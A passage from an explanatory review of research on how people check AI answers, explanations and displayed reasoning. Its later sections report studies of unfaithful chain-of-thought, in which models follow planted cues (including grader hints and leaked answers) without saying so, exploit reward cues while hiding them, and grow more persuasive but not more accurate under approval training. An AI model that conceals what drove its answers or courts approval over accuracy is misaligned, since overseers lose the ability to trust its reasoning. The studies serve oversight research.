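An obvious flaw in an explanation may not mean the answer is wrong, because the AI can be right for a bad reason. The reader then has to solve the problem from scratch or risk rejecting a correct answer. Verification can also be partial. Fok and Weld think that a path covering 90% of a maze would probably still help, because it would save most of the work.

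Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two. In three more, the team did outperform both, but it also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. All 29 results fit the claim, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were published, and it is easy to see an explanation as checkable after learning that people checked it.

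Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by each case's outcome, as an overreliance rate does, because an unsure person can sensibly defer to a more accurate AI and still be wrong. They instead call reliance appropriate when people side with whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. This is a fairer way to judge an individual, including a loan officer who skips a check that isn't worth making. Overreliance rates are still useful for comparing two interfaces if people see the same mix of right and wrong advice in both.

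### Tests with language models

Some answers from language models take much more effort to check than others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which is about models checking claims that users press on them, treats this effort as a property of the claim, not of the task. A reader can catch a wrong fact by looking it up, and can sometimes catch a wrong solution to a system of equations by substituting it into just one of them. An answer to an open question may be impossible to check.

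In practice, chatbots rarely give users an easy way to check a claim. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 chatbot responses that contained something checkable and received a reply from the user. In 31.9% of these responses, the chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, though the records may be missing some links that users saw. Telling readers that "studies show" something gives them more reason to believe it without making it easier to check.

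Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, which takes little effort (k is low) but can miss subtle faults (c is limited). *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers. Only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, and most relied heavily on seeing whether it worked. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

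Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's justification helps people verify its answer. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether answers to competition-level maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so the working may not have hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. These students could solve many of the problems themselves, so they may have learned little from the working that they could not figure out on their own.

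The researchers then used language models as judges in place of people and measured how well justifications separated right answers from wrong ones. Further training made the tested models much more accurate but did not make their errors consistently easier to detect. One model's errors became harder to detect after training on people's preferences. Among the wrong answers that judges had accepted without a justification, the share they caught when given one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Adding outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, helped, but rewording the justifications did not. These results support Fok and Weld, though the judges agreed only moderately with the students.

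An explanation can change which answers people accept even when they cannot check them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave hard science and maths problems to people who had finished school but lacked the training to solve them. The AI got half of the problems wrong. Based on the published figures, people who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. The rates were 75% and 58% for people who also saw an argument for the answer, and 68% and 47% for people who saw arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences on wrong answers could easily be chance. But the one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, whereas an argument that only made the AI seem competent would have increased both about equally.

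Raising the stakes also makes language models' users rely on the AI somewhat less. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one study of 843 people, some gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with access to the AI, those with these stakes asked for its advice on 4.53 of six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without stakes. They were also right more often (16% compared with 11%) and declined to answer more often (8% compared with 2%). People with the same stakes and no AI declined 41% of the time.

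The rule suggests why money did not have a larger effect. On those terms, anyone who is more than 50% sure should expect to gain by answering. In another of the studies, people with both stakes and AI advice reported an average confidence of 73.5, but only 17% of their answers were right. If they meant that figure as a percentage, answering made sense given how confident they were. A higher L makes people more careful about errors they think likely, but it has much less effect on errors they don't suspect.

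Making answers easy to check is not enough either. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people used a chatbot that was wrong on half of its answers, with a web search button beside it. Participants still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself, and some always checked while others never did. The chatbot also linked to its sources, which should have been the easiest way to check, but these sources made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited.

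A defender of the cost account can reply that people who trust chatbots have a low p and that people who dislike searching have a high k. That may be true, but if we can guess freely at each person's p and k, the rule would fit almost any behaviour. A more informative test is to change one quantity and predict the result in advance, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did. Some people do at least say they weigh the stakes. In the interviews and survey answers behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of users said they verified selectively, and a quarter said that whether they checked depended on the likely consequences of an error.

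### Where the two accounts differ

The cost account explains why the same path through a maze helped when drawn as a red line but not when written as a list of turns. If explanations worked only as signals of competence, the long list should have impressed people at least as much as the line. The competence account also doesn't explain why showing a path reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, or why a larger bonus reduced it.

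But effort alone cannot explain why an explanation would make people worse at rejecting errors, because a reader can ignore an explanation that is too laborious to check and be no worse off than without it. Yet Kim's participants accepted somewhat more wrong answers when a paragraph of explanation came with them, and GPT-4's rationales swayed screeners on matters of opinion. An explanation can have these effects only by changing what people believe, usually by lowering p.

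People may also mistake reading an explanation for checking the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of displaying a model's uncertainty led participants to report relying on the AI for 74.3% of questions, up from 67.5% without the display. One of them did not verify an answer because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". That person may have thought there was nothing left to look up, rather than having any special faith in the AI.

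The two accounts therefore describe different terms of the same rule, and an explanation can change several terms at once. A quicker check is not enough to keep someone checking who was only just willing to do so if the explanation reduces their suspicion by a larger proportion than the checking time. In the loan officer's case, the explanation cut the checking time by a quarter and the perceived chance of an error by half. To keep the officer checking, it would have had to cut the time to below 2.5 minutes or make errors easier to find.

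## How people read an AI's step-by-step reasoning

Showing an AI's reasoning should help people check its answers more effectively, because the error behind a wrong answer may be visible in the steps. How much it helps depends on whether readers can find the error.

Suppose the loan officer's system now shows its reasoning. It writes that the applicant earned an average of 3,000 a month last year, that income fell below 1,500 in two of those months, that repayments would be 1,000 a month, and that the applicant is therefore high-risk. To check this, the officer has to verify each step, for example by recalculating the average from the bank statements. The officer also has to notice anything missing, such as savings that would cover the two bad months, and judge whether the conclusion follows, since two bad months in a year may not make someone a high risk.

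Anyone with the statements can find a wrong average in the written reasoning, but the officer has to think of the savings account unprompted because it isn't there. An officer who already believes that the applicant is a bad risk may never ask whether the conclusion follows.

### Following the steps

A reasoning model's full working can be long and hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated several kinds of working and found the text from DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding. Summaries of the same text were easier. Palod and colleagues also showed some of their participants DeepSeek-R1's full working. In 56.5% of cases, these participants said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The figure was 83.0% among participants who instead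 read an argument that another model had written afterwards, although that argument had played no part in producing the answer. Designers have built interactive displays, such as ReTrace, to make long working easier to follow. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) cites ReTrace as a forerunner of its own display.

Layout may matter when the working is shorter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them GPT-5's working in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or factual questions, and the working averaged about four steps. To test error detection, the researchers gave each participant one problem in all six formats and planted a single error in some versions. Participants had to pick the faulty step or say there was no error. In the table, a false alarm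 means reporting an error in a sound version.

| Format | What the reader sees | Preferred overall | Errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | An answer, with no request for working | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain chain of thought | Steps in order | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Self-consistency | One of five attempts, with the level of agreement among them | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
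| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered in turn | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its use on the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Participants liked Plan-and-Solve best but did much worse with it than with a plain chain of thought. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check the reasoning. That seems right for Plan-and-Solve, although it was preferred by only 13 votes to 11. The evidence from Least-to-Most is less clear. Participants most often named it as the format that made errors easy to locate, and they located 90.5% of errors with it, but they also raised the most false alarms.

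These percentages come from few judgments. Each participant judged each format once, so 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent 2 and 5 false alarms among 26 sound versions. The difference in locating errors, probably 21 of 22 against 12 of 21, is less likely to be due to chance. The test was also easier than most real checking, because every planted error was a wrong calculation or a false premise, never a missing step, and participants who had seen the same problem in other formats could compare the versions.

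Even when people can follow the steps, they may not know which ones matter. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Participants scored between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentences a later sentence in a model's reasoning depended on. They used reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the model had depended on the deleted sentence. Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions in which they picked which of four earlier sentences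 a later one depended on.

Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better on it. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than with Qwen-3's (20.9%, which is below chance).

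In one question, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and a later sentence in the reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although it might seem to depend on an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the remark, the model instead generated a sentence about what it should work out first.

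This doesn't show that people are bad at checking logic, because participants who picked the restatement chose the sentence that logically supports the later one. The 60 metres also appeared in the problem, so the model could state the distance without that sentence. All the answers in the study were right, so participants had no wrong answers to catch. The finding matters when a reader spots a mistake, because reading alone may not tell them whether the model relied on the mistaken step. If the loan officer finds that the system got the average income wrong, the label could still be right, and the officer has to reassess the application to find out.

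### Noticing what is missing

A model can leave something out without writing a false sentence. In an example from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model had to evaluate an expression in which three of the four variables were zero. The answer was zero, but the model ignored that condition and produced a number in the tens of thousands. A reader who checked only the algebra could miss the main mistake, because finding it requires going back to the question.

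Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice such gaps. They showed each of 800 American online workers one moral scenario, consisting of a picture and a short text, with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable below it. The verdict matched the scenario's label in the source dataset in half of the cases.

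The researchers started with reasoning chains that two people had checked for errors. They left some chains error-free and added one error to each of the others. The error was either an omission, which removed a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction, which made one step conflict with another, or a hallucination, which added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. They also varied whether the wording sounded hedged, neutral or confident. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

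| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | When the verdict matched the label | When it did not | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but missed most of the omissions. Since 15.5% of them reported an error even in reasoning that had none, some who flagged an omission may have been reacting to something else.

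People who missed an error of any kind trusted the system almost as much as people who had read reasoning without errors (an average of 3.12 compared with 3.23). Average trust was 1.99 among those who noticed an error. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the reader both missed the error and gave a high rating for agreement or trust. This happened about half as often with contradictions (14.5%) and hallucinations (13.0%).

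Omissions are also the most common error in reasoning that nobody has tampered with. Park and colleagues collected explanations from six models on 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2 look for errors, with two people checking a sample. The paper reports omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of all the explanations, but this is more likely a share of the errors, since the paper also reports errors in only about a quarter of GPT-5.2's own explanations. The count also depends on how the checking model is prompted. In tests on planted omissions, models found 31% when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of error types to look for.

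An omission isn't always a fault, because people leave out steps they consider obvious and listeners fill them in without noticing. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have noticed a gap but thought it too obvious to mention. The 39.4% therefore probably understates how many gaps people could spot if the gaps mattered to them. But a reader who fills in a missing premise may supply one that the model never used. The loan officer might assume that the system had included the applicant's savings in its assessment, because any sensible assessor would.

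Highlighting the facts that the model used is one way to send readers back to the question. Nguyen and colleagues had models mark key facts in the question and the places in the working that used them, and showed these as coloured highlights. They asked 63 students to judge ten answers each to arithmetic and reading problems, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, and the errors were ones that models had made themselves. Each student saw working either with highlights or without.

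Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer on average, compared with 62 seconds without. They correctly accepted 84.5% of the right answers, up from 78.8%, but rejected only 54.8% of the wrong ones, down from 72.2%. Individual scores varied so much that the gain on right answers could easily be chance, but the drop on wrong answers is larger than chance would usually produce.

If both differences are real, the value of highlights depends on how often the model is right. By these figures, if 10 of 100 answers were wrong, readers with highlights would reject about 14 right answers instead of 19 and save about 25 minutes, but they would accept 4.5 wrong answers instead of 2.8. Highlights would increase the total number of correct judgments whenever the model was right more than about 75% of the time. Accepting more wrong answers in exchange for these gains could be worthwhile for homework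 but not for prescriptions.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test why highlights misled people. One possible reason is that highlights draw attention to the facts the model used, while a fact it overlooked may not be highlighted. Highlights may also make the reasoning look as if someone has already checked it against the question.

### Judging whether the conclusion follows

People seem to judge an AI's reasoning partly by whether they agree with its conclusion. In Park's study, 4% of readers reported an error in reasoning with no planted errors when the verdict matched the label, compared with 27% when it didn't. Readers also reported more of the planted errors when the verdict didn't match the label.

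The figures suggest that disagreeing with a verdict made readers quicker to report an error, but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. When the verdict matched their own view, readers flagged reasoning with contradictions 51 percentage points more often than clean reasoning. When it didn't, the difference was 55 points. For omissions, the differences were 27 and 21 points, respectively. Some of the extra error reports on "clean" reasoning may have been correct, since a chain that ends in the wrong verdict may well contain an error.

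Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). Both were lower when readers reported an error, but these correlations were weaker (−0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust). Park and colleagues conclude that people trust the system mainly because they agree with it. This is defensible on a moral question, where the reader has no answer key and the verdict is some evidence of whether the system shares their values. But it means high trust is weak evidence that anyone has checked the reasoning.

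Confident language also made readers less likely to report errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). Trust barely changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70. The reporting percentages seem to include reasoning without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for omissions, so a confident tone may do the most harm with the errors readers are already worst at catching.

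Expressions of certainty or doubt did change people's trust in an experiment in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 68 participants saw six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, with an AI's answer and its reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. People accepted the answer 96% of the time after certainty, 91% after neither and 84% after doubt. Their trust in the information, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.14 after certainty and 3.75 after doubt.

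The difference may come from how the two experiments presented confidence. Sun's participants read a separate sentence describing how sure the AI was, and each saw all three versions and could compare them. Park's participants saw a single case, with the confident or hedged words scattered through it. They may not have noticed the tone, but it could still have affected how closely they read.

Sun and colleagues also planted a flaw in half of the reasoning. People accepted the answer 86% of the time when the reasoning was flawed, compared with 94% when it was sound. The 86% may not reflect overreliance, because people can be right to accept an answer even when the reasoning is bad. In the Miami example, the flawed reasoning places the city in California and then on the Atlantic, but its conclusion that the city is not on the West Coast is correct. Several participants said that such mismatches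 made them wary, so they had noticed the flaw and used what they knew about the answer. The clearer problem is that people acted on the added sentence, even though the researchers attached it to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so it could not help them tell the two apart.

### When readers do well and when they do not

Most of the problems were too hard for Palod's participants to judge the answers from their own knowledge. Those who saw the model's full working accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with about 61% for those who saw only the answer. They accepted 54% of the wrong answers, about the same as the answer-only group. Those who saw a summary of the working accepted 66% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues say that full working persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, but in these figures it increased acceptance only of right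 answers. The groups were too small to settle which interpretation is correct, but the working at least did not help people catch mistakes.

Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the AI's full step-by-step reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not. But how helpful the reasoning seemed was a weak guide to whether the answer was correct. Based on the published figures, about 45% of answers were wrong when people found the reasoning helpful, compared with about 56% when they did not.

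*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, also found no benefit from displayed reasoning. In it, 559 people solved ten LSAT-style logic questions with help from an AI that was right on five of them. The researchers had predicted that displayed reasoning would improve scores. People who saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer did no better than people who saw only the answer, but they trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more. People who saw the full reasoning did worse than those who saw only the answer. All three groups overestimated how well they had done, the full-reasoning group by the most. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) also found that displayed reasoning raised trust, in a hiring experiment.

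The poor result for full working is hard to interpret. GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the other two groups, but its full working is hidden, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose questions on which both models performed equally well, but the smaller model's explanations may have been less clear. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, and could answer without pressing it. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is fairer, because both came from GPT-5.

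By contrast, Lim's participants located 95.5% of errors in plain chains of thought, and Nguyen's students rejected 72.2% of wrong answers shown without highlights. One difference is that Lim and Nguyen used mostly short problems in arithmetic, logic and reading, which many students could solve without help and so could check line by line against their own work. Palod's participants often could not tell a correct physics step from one that only looked plausible.

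Another difference is whether the error is visible in the text. Anyone who reads closely can find a wrong sum or a contradiction, and some of Kim's participants came to doubt the claim about Brazil's population this way. Park's readers caught far fewer omissions than contradictions, so this difference matters even when the readers, the subject and the kind of task stay the same.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. When a researcher changes one line of correct reasoning, the lines around it can still match the original. When a model makes its own mistake, the later steps may build on it consistently. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the errors that Nguyen's students caught were real.

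Most of these participants also knew that they were looking for errors. Park's questionnaire asked about errors directly, and Lim's participants had to name the faulty step. No one normally asks the loan officer to look for errors, so detection rates at work are probably lower. The best results also come from problems that many of the readers could have solved without an AI.

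## When the displayed reasoning is not what produced the answer

Readers can check whether a model's argument is sound by going through each step. But they can rarely tell from the text alone whether that argument is why the model gave its answer, because something the text doesn't mention may have influenced the model.

Suppose the loan officer sends the system an application with a note that reads "I expect we'll turn this one down". The system recommends refusal, and its displayed reasoning is that the repayments would take a third of the applicant's income, which is over the 30% limit in the bank's guideline. The figures are right and the guideline exists, but the reasoning doesn't mention the note, which decided the outcome. Without the note, the system would have recommended approval and given an equally sound argument that the applicant's savings justify an exception.

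The officer will probably take this as independent confirmation, when the system has only repeated the officer's own hunch with better arguments. The officer could discover this by submitting the same file without the note, but not by rechecking the figures. Researchers test faithfulness in much the same way.

### Planting a cue

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the procedure for measuring faithfulness. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, records the answer, say C, and then asks again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the cue counts as having influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning and decides whether the model acknowledged the cue there. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the judge finds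 that it did.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test at the AI company Anthropic with six types of cue. Young reports that, in their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more complete. When further training led a model to exploit such cues more often to earn its reward, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

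Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Across 10,276 answers influenced by a cue, the reasoning acknowledged the cue 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice what Chen's group had found. But Young's cues were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime, so these higher figures do not show that models have become more faithful.

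The definition of acknowledgement also matters a great deal. Young's main judge checked whether the reasoning relied on the cue to reach its answer. A second method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of models checked whether the reasoning relied on the cue only when the search found no match.

| Cue pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by word search first |
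|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata gives it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the cue was the professor's opinion, the second method found an acknowledgement almost every time, but the judge found one only about half the time. Much of the reasoning apparently mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer as though the opinion had made no difference. Readers would see the cue but not learn that it had determined the answer.

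By the main judge's count, models were least likely to acknowledge the claim that they had given the same answer before. When people ask a chatbot to double-check its work in the same conversation, it may similarly stick to its earlier answer and give new reasons for it.

The test can also mislead. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, so some of the switches Young counted may have had nothing to do with the content of the cue. Models may also be more likely to mention misleading cues than helpful ones. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. If that holds more widely, models are least likely to mention the shortcuts that usually give the right answer.

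Researchers can also change the reasoning instead of the question. In earlier work that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite all these changes, the model probably did not depend on the written reasoning. The results varied substantially from task to task, so a model that relies on its written reasoning for one kind of problem may not do so for another.

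A mention of an influence is therefore much more informative than its absence. Suppose the loan officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the note swayed the system, and finds no mention of the note in the reasoning. If the reasoning mentions such influences 70% of the time when they are present, and never mentions one that wasn't there, the chance falls to about 7%. If it mentions them only 25% of the time, the chance falls to about 16%.

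### Summaries of the reasoning

In many products, the officer would not see the full reasoning anyway. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what AI companies offered developers in May 2026. OpenAI provided only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could provide the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, which was the default for some of its models.

A summary of the reasoning can also omit what caused the answer. Even if the full reasoning mentioned the officer's note, the summary might leave it out as a passing detail and keep only the argument about income. The officer then could not tell whether the full reasoning had mentioned the note.

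Final answers often leave out influences that appear in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue. Words related to the cue appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was an extreme case, with such words in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases and in none of its answers.

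These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. Young points out that such searches miss paraphrases. They may also pick up innocent uses of everyday keywords such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation". A short answer that omits how the model reached it is not necessarily deceptive. Still, the full reasoning often contains information that the answer lacks. This supports an argument, which Young credits to the evaluation group METR, that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. How much of that information survives in a summary needs to be tested separately.

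Recent models can also do more without writing out any reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks its GPT-6 Astra model can complete this way "is greatly expanded".

### Training on human approval

Part of the problem may come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher. Raters see an answer and the argument for it but not what caused the answer, so they may approve a wrong answer if the argument is convincing enough.

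The share of answers that raters approve is

approval = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where q is the share of answers that are right, a is how often raters approve right answers, and b is how often they approve wrong ones (their overreliance rate). Training can raise approval by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing.

In an example with invented numbers, half of the answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 60%. Increasing the share of right answers by ten percentage points would bring approval to 64%, while getting raters to approve ten percentage points more of the wrong answers would bring it to 65%. In general, a small increase in the share of right answers raises approval by that increase times the gap between the two approval rates. The same increase in the approval rate for wrong answers raises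 overall approval by that increase times the share of answers that are wrong. Training therefore rewards accuracy less, compared with persuasion, when raters are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Raters also have preferences that have little to do with accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research showing that people tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. A model with this tendency would be especially likely to act on the loan officer's note.

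Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models for human approval makes their errors more convincing. They trained small language models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run it.

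After the training, people approved more of the models' work, although it was barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Some of the wrong answers came with invented statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training.

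*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later found serious problems with that training. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with one of the two reward models, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. It still had to argue for each choice, so its arguments can have had little to do with why it chose that letter.

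A reward model that has not seen the passage can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so a and b in the formula are nearly equal and there is little to gain from accuracy. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the model's reward rise at the expense of accuracy. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain all of the original result.

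They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen's group replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people who evaluate AI answers often can't check everything either. That may be true of some rating work, but the original paper did not mention it, and a rater who has seen part of a passage still knows more than one who has seen none.

People in the 2024 study did accept more wrong answers, so the study still suggests that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate if the person or system rewarding it cannot check its answers. It does not show that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive exists. Zhu's group found that AI judges caught fewer of one model's errors after it had been trained on people's preferences, which is some further evidence that the incentive matters.

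Developers can remove much of this incentive where they can mark answers automatically, as in mathematics. But this training rewards a right answer whether or not the displayed reasoning reflects how the model reached it, so it can make a model more accurate without making its reasoning more faithful.

### What an unfaithful argument is still good for

One reply is that if an argument is good, it does not matter whether it produced the model's answer. The validity of a mathematical proof does not depend on what led the model to write it, and a reader who has checked the proof no longer needs to trust the model. Lim and colleagues take a similar position in their study of reasoning formats. They ask only whether displayed reasoning helps people evaluate the answer, and do not treat it as a record of the model's computation.

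Checking the displayed reasoning catches errors when a reader can compare it with something other than the AI's own text, and when passing that check settles whether the answer is correct. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) diagnosed errors in a model's reasoning by searching the web or comparing the steps with what they already knew.

The reply is weaker when a decision depends on weighing several considerations. The arguments about the 30% guideline and about savings are both sound, and the officer's note determined which one the officer read. Checking every line of the guideline argument would not reveal the savings argument. The officer would have to look for reasons to approve the loan, and nothing in the displayed reasoning would prompt them to do so.

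The stated reason gives an applicant who wants to contest the refusal something to respond to, but it may not be what caused the refusal. The applicant could ask for a smaller loan to get under the 30% limit and be refused again, with a different argument that was also sound, because the officer had attached the same note.

A sound argument that played no part in a decision is not enough when somebody has to account for that decision. An auditor reviewing a refused application needs the actual reason for the refusal, and the substitute argument can also conceal unequal treatment. If the system enforces a guideline only when an officer's note about the applicant is discouraging, every refusal will have a sound reason on file. The auditor would discover the problem only by comparing those refusals with the approvals of similar applicants.

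## What is lost when only the AI reasons

A loan officer who reviews an AI's recommendations makes them more accurate only by correcting more mistakes than the officer introduces. When a decision has only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, review changes accuracy by

e × c − (1 − e) × f

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Here c covers every error, including those in cases that the reviewer never stopped to check, so it equals 100% minus the overreliance rate. The underreliance rate is f.

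The table shows the results when the same reviewer works with each of three AI systems. The reviewer catches 40% of the AI's errors and overrides 3% of its right answers.

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60 | 25.5 | 88.5% |
| 93% | 28 | 27.9 | 93.0% |
| 98% | 8 | 29.4 | 95.9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to override by mistake. When the AI's error rate is below about 7%, this reviewer makes the results worse. To improve on the AI that is right 98% of the time while still catching 40% of its errors, the reviewer would have to override fewer than about 1 in 120 of its right answers.

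Both outcomes occurred in Kim's experiment with the fictitious AI Theta. Participants who read its explanations were slightly less accurate than Theta alone, and those who got only links to sources were slightly more accurate. A reviewer who accepts everything has a c and an f of zero and adds nothing, although other people may believe someone has checked the decisions.

### When it is better to defer

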